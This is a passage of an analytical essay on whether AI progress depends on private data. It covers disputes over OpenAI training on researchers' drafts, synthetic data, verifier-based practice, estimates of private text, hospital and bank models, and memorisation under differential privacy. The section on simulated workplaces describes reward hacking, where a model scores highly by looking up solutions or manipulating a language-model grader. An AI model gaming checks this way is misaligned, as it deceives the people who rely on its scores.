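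In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI says that it set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems on September 1, after hearing a rumor that someone had resolved two of them. It denies that its researchers or AI agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It also points out that, for the Euler equations, the pair's proof has an outside force acting on the fluid, while its own doesn't. But OpenAI "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely.

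OpenAI flatly denies that an agent looked up the drafts while working on the proof. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, added that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access, according to TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. But OpenAI left open the possibility that it had trained the model on the drafts beforehand. The dates don't rule this out, since Buckmaster dates the pair's Euler result to August 15 and OpenAI had been training the new model since August 28.

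There are other explanations for any resemblance between the proofs. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The rumor also gave OpenAI a reason to think such a problem was within reach, even if no data left Codex.

TNW identified the facts that would help most: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and whether it will release its agents' logs. The plan matters because OpenAI may train on data from a personal Codex account unless the user opts out, but not on API traffic unless the customer opts in. Even proof that OpenAI trained on the drafts would not show that they contributed to the result, because nobody can reliably trace a model's output to particular training data.

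Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, has a similar complaint. He and a colleague had spent months working on related problems in ChatGPT before OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its Astra model had built the first non-sofic group, a long-sought object in algebra. Thom asked OpenAI's researchers whether the model had trained on his chats or could look them up. One replied that this had not happened. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reported that Thom now thinks the reply covered only looking up the chats, not training on them. He had switched off training on his chats on June 29, but that setting didn't cover earlier conversations, and a user can't check whether it works. Thom doesn't claim to have proof, but he wants OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial.

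Neither case shows that OpenAI broke its terms, but both show a weakness in relying on consent to get the most valuable data. Researchers with unpublished ideas have the most to lose from training, and they have to trust the developer's account of what it did with their data. Privacy technology could help, because users could send their chats encrypted to an enclave and use attestation to verify that the code handling the chats didn't pass them on for training.

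### Why owners refuse

A company may refuse to share its data even if it trusts the developer to keep every promise. In June 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable* that models could absorb the expertise of people and organizations and turn it into a commodity. He compared this to the first phase of globalization, when outsourcing hollowed out industrial regions while national GDP figures looked fine. He argued that society would not tolerate a future in which companies everywhere give up value to "a few models that eat everything they see".

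Nadella advises each company to keep its learning to itself. The company would test models privately on the results it cares about, train them on records of its own work, and make its institutional knowledge searchable. The test of success is whether it can replace the general model without losing the expertise it has built on top. Bridgewater's project fits this description well. OpenAI lets API customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) and does not use that data to train its general models. In both cases a model learns from private data, but the company that supplied the data keeps the benefit.

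Microsoft would profit from this advice. It sells the cloud services on which companies would build such systems, and its own models trail the best ones, as The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* pointed out. It is also OpenAI's biggest financial backer, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*, so it also benefits from the concentration that Nadella warns about. The Decoder noted that his tone has changed since March 2025, when he said that models were becoming commodities, and that he now worries the same will happen to companies' knowledge.

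Ellison's argument also gives companies a reason to refuse, though he doesn't draw that conclusion. If models are interchangeable because they all learn from public data, a company's advantage comes from its private data. Letting a shared model train on that data would give the advantage away.

Privacy technology doesn't remove this objection. Federated learning and differential privacy could protect an insurer's raw claims and the people in them, but the model would still learn a fraud pattern that thousands of claims share, and rival insurers could use that pattern. The insurer could ask for enough noise to hide its entire contribution, but the model would learn almost nothing from the insurer's data.

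### How much of the gap contracts can close

The case for contracts and consent looks strongest for post-training, where developers need good problems, checkable answers and examples of skilled work. They can get all of these from willing users and paid experts, and can generate some training material themselves. A few hundred specialists may be more useful than a large archive of mostly routine email.

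Pretraining is different because the volume of data matters. The owners of messaging apps and social platforms hold enormous amounts of text but have little reason to license it to a competitor, and neither better contracts nor enclaves will change that.

Hospital and bank records are hard to get for another reason. They describe people who never signed the contract, so an owner that wants to sell them may not have the right to. Privacy technology can help more here, at least where the law treats protected processing more leniently than a plain transfer of records.

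As with payment per use, the best candidates for privacy technology are owners who want to sell their data and have the right to, but distrust the buyer. Besides publishers, these might include hospitals that want better diagnostic models and don't compete with the developer. Nobody seems to have measured how much useful data such owners hold. So far, developers have changed their consumer terms, given away usage and hired experts to get data. Those are the cheaper options, so we can't infer much from them about what developers would do if consent and contracts no longer supplied enough.

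## The case that progress will come from generated data and practice

Developers that run short of text to buy or collect could also make their own. On this view, general models will improve mainly by practicing on tasks that software can score and by training on text that other models write. Hospital and bank records would still be valuable to their owners, but the most capable models would improve without them.

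### After "peak data"

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that the world had reached "peak data". He predicted that pretraining in its current form would end, because computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). He compared data to a fossil fuel, according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. He suggested AI agents, synthetic data, and models that weigh several answers before choosing one as ways forward.

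Pretraining didn't end, but developers changed what they trained on. In November 2025 Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini, said that the jump from Gemini 2.5 to 3.0 was as big as any his team had seen. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026) sets his remark beside Sutskever's. OpenAI highlighted synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5, according to *BeyondWeb* (2025). *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a Chinese model that was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens and then practiced in real and simulated environments. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models, four of which trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, including about 10 trillion written by other models.

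### Attempt, score, update

OpenAI's o1 started the current wave of practice with math and coding problems, according to Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter. Each task pairs a question $Q$ with a verifier $V$, a program that decides whether an answer is right. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a loop in which the model writes several answers $a_1, \ldots, a_G$ to the same question and the verifier gives each one a score $r_i = V(a_i)$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the successful answers more likely and the others less likely.

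In a common version of the method called GRPO, what matters is how each answer did relative to the rest of the group. Leaving out some refinements, the change to the weights $\theta$ is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid Q)$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average score and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid Q)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a_i$. Suppose 2 of 64 attempts succeed. The average is about 0.03, so each success gets a weight of +0.97 and each failure a weight of −0.03. If all 64 succeed or all 64 fail, every term is zero and the model learns nothing.

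Task builders therefore put a lot of effort into getting the difficulty right. Several people who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted the model to pass a task at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one said a developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

Running so many attempts takes a lot of computing infrastructure. The Chinese company Kuaishou, for instance, built a system that runs tens of thousands of sandboxes (isolated computers where a model can try out code) at once, according to the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026).

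Most of the tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and one company estimates that a developer then spends about $2,400 on computing per task. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, if none of the money went on building the environments.

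### How developers make training text

The cheapest synthetic data is rephrased text. A model rewrites a web page, perhaps as an encyclopedia article or as questions and answers. Tramel, a researcher at the chip maker NVIDIA, gives the example of a sentence about California's electricity in 2019: the state generated about 285 terawatt-hours, nearly a fifth of it from solar power. The rewrite changes the wording and keeps the figures. Tramel estimates that a small model on 2024 chips can do this for $14 to $35 per billion tokens, and expects the price to fall to 8 to 40 cents by 2028. Even at the 2024 price, 10 trillion tokens would cost at most $350,000.

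Developers also generate material that is rare on the web, such as worked reasoning. The *K2-Horizon* team had two open models write out solutions to about 250 million math problems. It had no comparable collection of programming tasks, so it generated 259 million. A model given the same request repeatedly writes similar problems, so the team varied the prompts. Each prompt combined a standard algorithm, a snippet of real code, and random settings for difficulty, style and subject.

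The filtering was light. The team threw out solutions that exceeded a length limit or contained stray control markers, and removed the "Good luck!" that ended 73% of the programming tasks. It also compressed samples to look for repetition, since repetitive text shrinks more. But it didn't check the math answers or run the code. It reasoned that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and that throwing it away would make the data less varied. The team was stricter where checking was easy, as in writing exercises with rules such as word limits, where it kept only the responses that a program had confirmed met every rule.

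### How far synthetic text goes

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion weights on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. Models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen) five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text by itself was no better than web text, and textbooks that a model had written from scratch were clearly worse. The web text was unfiltered, so some of the gain may come from cleaning up junk that a frontier developer would already have discarded.

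Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used a harder baseline, a carefully filtered web collection called DCLM. They trained models of 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on DCLM gave an average of 13.77. Training on a mixture of original pages and pages that a small model had rewritten as tables, each with a question and answer, gave 17.18. Purely synthetic text did worse than a mixture in all four formats they compared, mainly because the models lost some of their everyday language sense.

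These results bear on model collapse, the loss of variety when models train on other models' output over many generations. Tramel notes that in the well-known demonstration of collapse, new data replaced the earlier data in each generation, whereas developers keep the real text and add generated text to it. Kang and colleagues found no decline with rephrased text but some signs of collapse with the textbooks.

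*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) measures how much real text the rewriting can replace, which neither earlier experiment does. The researchers gave a small model only 200 million tokens of web text and as much training as it could use. With 32 rewrites of every document, the model did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text, and the gains from adding rewrites had almost stopped. A better method, which inserts model-written explanations between parts of a document, raised the figure to 1.80.

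If those ratios held for all public text, rewriting it would provide the equivalent of about five to eight months of dataset growth at the historical rate of 2.4-fold a year. The experiment was tiny and the ratios may differ at frontier scale, but it suggests that rewriting only postpones a shortage. The case for doing without private data therefore depends mostly on practice.

### What the results of 2026 show about data

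The best evidence for practice comes from fields where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations was one of many results. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics in about six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

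OpenAI released a solution to an old question about linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under constraints. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the question one of the two big open problems in optimization. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

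It's hard to see how patient notes or bank transfers would have helped with any of this. In all three fields, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a proof checker can confirm it automatically. A test suite can often check a program in seconds. A developer can let a model try such problems thousands of times and have it learn from the few attempts that work.

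Still, the leading companies don't disclose enough to show which data produced these results, so outsiders can't settle Buckmaster's question about his drafts.

The *K2-Horizon* models are easier to examine because the team released the pretraining data and the code that generates the rest of the training data. The listed sources include medical research papers but no patient or bank records. The largest model still beat two versions of GPT-5.6 on τ³-Banking, a test of customer service in banking, though it did less well on expert-level science. This case is also imperfect, because much of the synthetic text came from GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose training data isn't public.

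Success in mathematics may also be a poor guide to other work. A founder of a company that builds practice environments told Barber and Denain that math tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other skills.

### What generated data cannot supply

Trask and Strahm object that synthetic data is "merely a compressed form of the data it is derived from". This is true of facts about the world. A model could rewrite the sentence about California a million times without learning how much electricity the state generated in 2020.

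*It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company PleIAs, shows both the power of the method and this limit. PleIAs trained small models entirely on about 80 billion synthetic tokens, generated mostly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Its 600-million-weight model came within 5 points of a similar-sized Qwen model on multiple-choice tests after training on a small fraction as many tokens, but fell well behind on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. When Niklaus and colleagues trained their own model on the same data, it scored 10.03, well below the 13.77 for a model trained on filtered web text.

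*K2-Horizon* describes some of its work as "decompressing the web". After each high-quality web page of sufficient length, a program adds questions about the page, such as how often a certain letter occurs, and computes the answers. The paper accepts that this adds no information, but it makes explicit what a careful reader could have worked out. A proof likewise adds no information to the accepted axioms it follows from, yet it can be hard to find.

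The objection applies less to practice because the score comes from outside the training text. When a program fails its tests, the result is information that no document contained. But this works only if there is a way to check the answer.

Answers in medicine, finance and office work often can't be checked quickly. It can take years to learn whether a treatment worked or a borrower will default, and nobody can write a program that recognizes good advice. *SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on objective answers a "bottleneck of verifiability". It proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning instead, but well-structured reasoning can still lead to the wrong diagnosis. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) also proposes a way to train on problems whose answers a program can't verify.

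### Simulated workplaces and grading rules

The more common reply is to build the missing check. Barber and Denain describe startups that make working copies of spreadsheets, Slack, Salesforce and Bloomberg terminals. In a copy of Excel, the task might be to turn a raw dataset into a table of revenue by region, which a grader compares with a reference solution. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of Slack can cost about $300,000.

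When a task has no single right answer, an expert can write a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain, and a language model can grade each attempt against it. An accountant's rubric for an expense report might require the correct tax code, a receipt for every item and a warning about a duplicate claim. This turns part of the accountant's judgment into a score without using any company's real accounts.

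The main danger is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model might look up the solution, or find the fix for a bug in a later version of the same code. The people who spoke to Barber and Denain consistently said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of an environment. A rubric is probably easier to cheat than a proof checker, because the grader is itself a language model that can be manipulated into giving a high score. Bugs are another problem. One researcher at an AI lab said that many of the website copies on offer are too buggy to be useful.

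A simulation also contains only what its designers put into it. It can teach a model to investigate a suspicious payment and file a report, but it won't include a kind of fraud its designers have never heard of, which a bank's real records might contain. Practice is therefore likely to help most with office work, where the aim is to follow a known procedure correctly, and less with discovering patterns in how patients or customers behave.

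### Predictions for 2028 and 2030

If this view is right, progress should not visibly slow in 2028, Epoch AI's median estimate of when developers will have used all public text. By then synthetic text should make up most of the pretraining data for leading models, compared with a little under half for *K2-Horizon*. Developers should be spending much more on practice tasks, and on the computing to run them, than on licensed archives. No leading general model should have gained measurably from records that its developer could reach only through privacy technology. Hospitals and banks would still run these models on their own files.

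By 2030, general models should perform well in medicine, finance and office work after practicing mostly in simulations. Training would still use some private records, but these would be small sets of cases with known outcomes for the verifier, which developers could buy or commission.

If Trask and Strahm are right, progress should instead slow as public text runs out, until data owners get the control that would persuade them to open their archives. If developers get private data mainly through contracts and consent, their training summaries should show purchased data and user data growing faster than synthetic data, still without privacy technology.

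The case for generated data and practice would weaken most if models kept improving at mathematics and code while their medical and financial skills leveled off. It would weaken further if a developer with access to real records then pulled ahead in medicine and finance.

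## How much capability private data would add

Private data could improve a frontier model by adding volume or by covering things that public text leaves out. The promise of "a million times more data" is about volume, and it falls to a few hundred times if you count only text. The case for coverage is stronger. Hospitals, banks and payment companies have trained models on their own records, and some of these predict illness, default and fraud much better than older systems.

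### What the 180 zettabytes contain

Trask and Strahm's billion-to-one ratio compares 180 zettabytes of data of every kind with the 180 terabytes of text used to train Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. They don't say how much of the 180 zettabytes is text. Villalobos and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the world created, captured or copied 33 zettabytes of data in a single year, which also has no breakdown by type. That estimate counts copies, so a nightly backup adds to the total without adding any information.

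Video could account for most of the 180 zettabytes. High-definition video takes roughly 5 megabits, or 625,000 bytes, per second. Villalobos and colleagues treat a second of video as worth about 30 tokens of text, which is 180 bytes at Trask and Strahm's rate of six bytes per token. A byte of video is therefore worth about 1/3,500 as much as a byte of text. If the 180 zettabytes were all video, with no clip stored twice, they would be worth about 290,000 Llama 4 datasets instead of a billion.

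That would still be a huge amount, but much of it would teach a model very little. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the 7 billion camera chips made in 2020 could film 200 quadrillion seconds of video in a year. At the same bit rate, the footage would fill about 125 zettabytes, more than two thirds of the total, even if most of it showed empty corridors. Astronomy and genomics data would come to about a million trillion tokens at face value, but it is noisy and repetitive, and nobody knows how much it would help a language model.

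Developers also couldn't use a million times more data in pretraining even if they had it. Rearranging Villalobos and colleagues' formula for the optimal dataset size gives $C = 0.3D^2$, so the computation $C$ has to grow with the square of the number of tokens $D$. A dataset a million times larger than Llama 4's 30 trillion tokens would require $2.7 \times 10^{38}$ operations, about five billion times as many as the training run that Epoch AI expected in 2028.

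### How much private text there is

Email is the largest pool that Villalobos and colleagues count. They start from 300 billion emails a day, assume that a tenth are unique and average 50 words each, and arrive at about 625 trillion tokens a year. For messaging, they multiply the 100 billion messages a day that Meta's apps handled in 2020 by an average length of 5.66 words. They convert that length to 4.5 tokens, which looks like a mistake, because at their own rate of 0.8 words per token it should be about 7. Correcting it raises the yearly total from 165 trillion tokens to about 260 trillion.

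Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 80 billion tokens of clinical notes from one health system, NYU Langone Health in New York, for *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*. If each of the 310 health systems in Cosmos, a database shared by users of Epic's medical records software, held as many, the total would be about 25 trillion tokens. This estimate is probably too high because NYU Langone is a large system.

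Coded records, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and lab results, take up much less space. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) got 151 billion tokens from 8.5 billion encounters in Epic's Cosmos database. Cosmos now covers 23 billion encounters, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

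Payment data is compact too. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026), a model of customers of the banking app Revolut, used about 8.6 tokens per event. Visa processes more than 300 billion transactions a year (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025, *TREASURE*).

| Private data | Inputs | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 300 billion a day, a tenth of them unique, 50 words each | 625 trillion a year |
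| Messages on Meta's apps | 100 billion a day, 7 tokens each | 260 trillion a year |
| Closed social platforms | Posts on four large sites, scaled up by their share of web traffic | 760 trillion in total |
| Clinical notes | 310 health systems with 80 billion each | 25 trillion in total |
| Visa payments | 300 billion a year, 8.6 tokens each | 2.6 trillion a year |
| Coded medical records in Cosmos | 23 billion encounters, 18 tokens each | 0.4 trillion in total |

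A developer who could get ten years of email at this rate (6,250 trillion tokens), all the messages stored on chat apps (about 1,600 trillion after the same correction) and everything on the closed platforms would have about 8,600 trillion tokens. That is 17 times the raw text of the indexed web and nearly 300 times the Llama 4 dataset. Datasets growing 2.4-fold a year from the size of Llama 4's would reach that total in about six and a half years. The text would take up about one part in 3.5 million of the 180 zettabytes.

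These figures are rough, and the table omits internal company documents, which nobody seems to have counted separately. OpenMined estimates that people write 55,000 trillion tokens a year in total, about 60 times the email and messages in the table. Even if that estimate is right, most of the text belongs to people and companies who have not agreed to share it.

All the medical and payment data in the table comes to less than a tenth of the 300 trillion usable tokens of public text. These records would add little to the size of a pretraining run, so any value they have must come from their content.

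### Models trained on patient records

Epic trained its models, which Waxler and colleagues introduced as Comet, on the coded medical histories of 118 million patients. Each history becomes a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a drug order, a lab result or the passage of three months, and the model learns to predict the next event. To estimate a patient's risk of an event such as a stroke, it generates many possible futures and counts how many include one. If 9 of 60 do, the estimated risk is 15%.

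Waxler and colleagues compared Comet with models they trained separately for each of 78 tasks. They usually measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above one who didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The largest Comet model scored 0.770 at predicting which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days, against 0.717 for the best specialized model. It also did better on most outcomes for type 2 diabetes, but did worse on every diagnosis task for patients with high cholesterol, which the researchers could not explain.

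Larger Comet models consistently did better, and performance on most tasks showed no sign of leveling off. But even the largest has only a billion weights. Waxler and colleagues found that models of medical events need about 1,000 training tokens per weight, compared with about 20 for models of ordinary text. To train the largest model, they went through their records roughly 12 times. So one of the largest collections of patient records in the world was enough only for a model a fraction of the size of GPT-3. Comet also can't write a sentence, because its 7,105 tokens all stand for medical events and related markers.

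Epic now calls the model Curiosity and plans to include it in its software in March 2027, Fierce Healthcare reports. Twenty organizations are helping to validate it. In a study of 3,000 patients who went home from an emergency department with abdominal pain, Curiosity beat a conventional model at predicting who would come back and be admitted. A frontier developer can't buy the same data, because access to Cosmos "cannot be purchased", according to Epic's *About Cosmos*. The NHS in England has a comparable project called Foresight.

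Jiang and colleagues used doctors' notes instead of codes, training a family of language models called Lang1 on the 80 billion tokens from NYU Langone and 627 billion tokens of web text. They tested it on five predictions, including death in the hospital, length of stay and whether an insurer would refuse a claim. Without further training, the models they tested, including general ones, did poorly on everything except predicting death. After fine-tuning on past cases with known outcomes, the billion-weight Lang1 beat fine-tuned general models of up to 70 billion weights by 0.036 to 0.068 in AUROC. Those general models date from 2024 and early 2025, so a current frontier model with the same fine-tuning might close some of the gap.

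Most of the predictive skill came from fine-tuning on labeled outcomes. Lang1's predictions stayed close to chance throughout pretraining, although its reading comprehension improved. For readmission, a model fine-tuned without pretraining scored about 0.70, and pretraining added another 0.07, some of which must have come from the web text. The fine-tuning set contained at most 742 million tokens, less than 1% as many as the clinical notes used in pretraining. A developer who wanted this ability would therefore need labeled cases much more than a large archive of notes.

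General language models can't make up for a lack of patient data by reasoning alone. In *GLoC-EHR* (2026), models with no training on patient records scored far below every trained model at three hospital predictions, and asking them to reason step by step made their scores worse. But what they learn from public text is useful. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) adapted a language model to records written out in words, then replaced the words with bare codes. The AUROC for predicting deaths in intensive care dropped from 0.887 to 0.772, presumably because the model already knew a good deal about what terms like "septic shock" mean before it was trained on patient records.

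### Models trained on transactions

Revolut trained its model, PRAGMA, on 24 billion events, including payments, trades and taps in the app, from 26 million users in 111 countries. Ostroukhov and colleagues hid parts of each user's history and trained the model to fill them in, then adapted it to tasks such as predicting loan defaults. The largest version has a billion weights and took about two weeks to train on 32 graphics chips, which is tiny by frontier standards.

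The results varied a lot by task. In credit scoring, the largest version did 130% better than Revolut's existing model on a measure of picking out rare cases, and 12% better on AUROC. It also caught 65% more fraud, but was only 2% to 3% better at predicting which customers would be profitable. At spotting subscriptions, a model a hundred times smaller did almost as well, a pattern that *CADENCE* (2026) also notes. Revolut reports only relative changes, so outsiders can't tell whether its credit scoring went from poor to fair or from good to excellent.

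Only part of the gain came from pretraining on everyone's data. In credit scoring, the middle-sized version did 98% better than Revolut's existing model on the rare-case measure, but only 13% better than an identical model trained from scratch on past loans alone. The same design without pretraining would therefore have beaten Revolut's model by about 75%. Adding a general text model from NVIDIA to read the transaction descriptions improved the score by another 16%. Pretraining helped most where examples were scarce, as in predicting which people who had abandoned a credit application would open a follow-up message.

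Visa's model, TREASURE, predicts a cardholder's next purchase and how the payment network will respond to the current one, for instance by declining it. Yeh and colleagues report that it detects abnormal behavior 111% better than the systems Visa was using. Like PRAGMA's developer, Visa compared its model with its own earlier ones on its own data, and neither company tested a frontier model on the same tasks.

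### BloombergGPT

BloombergGPT is the best-known case against specialized training data. In 2023 Bloomberg, the financial information company, trained this 50-billion-weight language model on a mix of financial documents and general text. Within months GPT-4, which had no special access to Bloomberg's archives, matched or beat it on several tests, such as judging the tone of financial news and answering questions about company reports.

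GPT-4 had evidently learned those skills from public text, and its greater scale outweighed Bloomberg's specialized collection. Private text that resembles what is already on the web, such as a bank's market commentary, would therefore probably add little. The result has less bearing on private records, because most of BloombergGPT's financial text came from the public web and the tests used the kind of documents that companies and news outlets publish. Nothing like the transactions behind PRAGMA and TREASURE exists in bulk online.

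### Stored records and unrecorded know-how

Will Depue, who has worked at OpenAI, goes much further in his essay *A Stargate for Data* (2026). He argues that today's models nearly always underperform where data is private, expensive, not digitized or missing. He thinks models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at coding if developers had as much training material for them. He attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity largely to deliberate data collection. He estimates that AI developers already spend about $7 billion a year with data suppliers, and expects that to exceed $100 billion by 2030.

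Depue also thinks the last pieces of data may be the most valuable. A dataset that improves a model by 1% could be worth a great deal if it takes the model from doing 99% of a job to doing all of it.

Another explanation for the pattern he describes is that models do best where a computer can check the answers, as in code and formal mathematics. Law is a useful case for telling the explanations apart. Courts and legislatures publish enormous amounts of text, yet Depue lists legal advice among the fields that lag behind. Either models lack the material that lawyers keep confidential, such as client files and negotiations, or the trouble is that nobody can quickly check whether advice was good. Private files would help with the second problem only if they recorded how each case turned out.

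Depue's "dark matter" of the internet includes tacit knowledge and undocumented processes that exist only inside organizations or in people's heads. Privacy technology can't unlock these because no one has recorded them. A bank's files may show that an underwriter approved a loan despite a missed payment, but not that she knew the borrower's main customer had just paid a large overdue bill. To learn her reasoning, a developer would have to ask her or watch her work.

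Records with outcomes fall in between. A model trained on thousands of similar loans that were repaid could learn when to overlook a missed payment without anyone explaining the rule. Bridgewater's model improved more with its experts' labeled examples than with written instructions, which suggests that a model can pick up know-how this way. Companies delete other records before anyone can use them, so Depue wants developers to persuade important companies to stop, even before any deal to buy the data.

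Paying people to write down what they know works best in small amounts. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, less than a third of the public stock of usable text. Their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The same money would add much more capability if spent on hard cases with expert answers.

A reader who replied to Depue's essay made a strong objection to his plan, arguing that if scarce data becomes more valuable, its owners gain bargaining power, and most large companies will insist on at least zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store what they send. Like Nadella, the reader would prefer models that learn inside each company, but that learning would not improve the next general release.

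### Which abilities would improve

In medicine, the most likely gain is in forecasting what will happen to individual patients. For most of the liver, pancreas, bile duct and joint diseases that Waxler and colleagues studied, the model Comet estimated at least a 10% risk of the correct diagnosis for more than a quarter of patients, weeks before their doctors recorded it. Some of those doctors may already have suspected the disease and ordered tests, which would have been part of the model's input. Combining private records from many hospitals could also reveal how rare conditions develop, because any one hospital sees too few cases.

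These gains spread unevenly within medicine. Lang1 predicted readmissions at another hospital almost as well after training on NYU's cases (0.664) as after training on that hospital's own (0.677). Fine-tuning it on readmissions raised its AUROC for predicting deaths from 0.56 to 0.84, but fine-tuning it on insurance denials lowered that AUROC to 0.30, far worse than guessing. If training on one hospital task can make a model much worse at another, there is little reason to assume that patient records would make a general model better at law or programming.

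In finance, private data would mainly help models detect fraud and predict defaults. What a model learns in one business transfers to related ones. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), which describes a card-fraud model from the payments company Ant International, reports that adapting the model to a new business worked 34.5% better than training the same design from scratch. But a frontier developer would need a continuing supply of transactions, because this knowledge goes out of date. Ostroukhov and colleagues used only 25 months of events for PRAGMA, partly because older ones may reflect habits and products that no longer exist. Most users of a general model would also never ask it to score a payment.

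Company files are the private data most likely to improve AI capability in general. Office work is similar across many companies, and emails, contracts and project plans are text, which language models already handle well. A model trained on records of thousands of projects, from first proposal to final result, might learn to plan long tasks, notice when one is going wrong and recover from mistakes. Those skills would be useful in almost any field.

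This is also where the evidence is weakest. PRAGMA, TREASURE and Comet use structured records and Lang1 uses clinical notes, so none of them shows how a large collection of ordinary company documents would affect a general model. The nearest evidence is Bridgewater's result on six tasks at one firm. Models could also learn many of the same skills from simulated offices and paid experts. Real files would be better mainly because they contain mistakes, exceptions and bad decisions that nobody thinks to simulate, but companies may be least willing to share those files.

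## What it costs to train a large model with differential privacy

Training on hospital notes and payment records may make a model much better, but a model that repeats them can harm the people they describe. Differential privacy is the only one of the three technologies that limits what the finished model can reveal, but the noise it adds makes the model worse. The largest open language model pretrained with differential privacy has a billion weights and performs about as well as a model from 2019.

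### What trained models reveal

Most models can't reproduce most of their training text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost entirely, including *1984*, and produced a nearly exact copy of the first Harry Potter novel when given the book's opening words. Famous novels are unusual because copies and quotations of them are all over the web.

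Doctors often paste text from one visit's note into the next, so a model may see the same facts about one patient many times. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5, a model with 9 billion weights, on 378,035 family-medicine notes about 26,948 patients. They then measured how much the model revealed to people who already knew different things about a patient.

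Someone who knew only public facts about a patient, such as age and occupation, learned almost nothing about the patient's diagnoses, but someone who knew the details of a recent appointment, as a billing clerk or relative might, learned far more. In the second case, 95.9% of the model's generated notes contained passages copied word for word from the patient's records. The notes also identified patients who had had an abortion (AUROC 0.91) and patients with HIV (AUROC 0.82). These scores were about 0.3 lower for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, so the model was mostly reproducing what it had memorized.

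An ordinary hospital project would probably leak less, because the notes in this test still had names and every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis. Ronaghi and colleagues also tested the model before any post-training, which could have curbed the copying. About 36% of the copied text was standard template wording, such as lists of symptoms the patient didn't have. But of the revealing passages unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes, which probably made the model more likely to memorize them.

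### What epsilon and delta promise

Because epsilon limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, it also limits what an attacker can learn about the person behind the record. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain woman's record was among the HIV patients' notes used to train a model. Leaving delta aside, at an epsilon of 2 the insurer's odds could grow at most 7.4-fold after seeing the model, raising its estimate to about 7%. At an epsilon of 10, the odds could grow 22,000-fold and the estimate could reach 99.6%, so the guarantee would rule out almost nothing.

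Delta, the allowance for failure, must be very small. A procedure that published each person's full record with a probability of one in a thousand would satisfy differential privacy with a delta of 0.001, but it would expose about a thousand people in a database of a million. Researchers therefore usually set delta at about one divided by the number of people, or lower.

### How private training works

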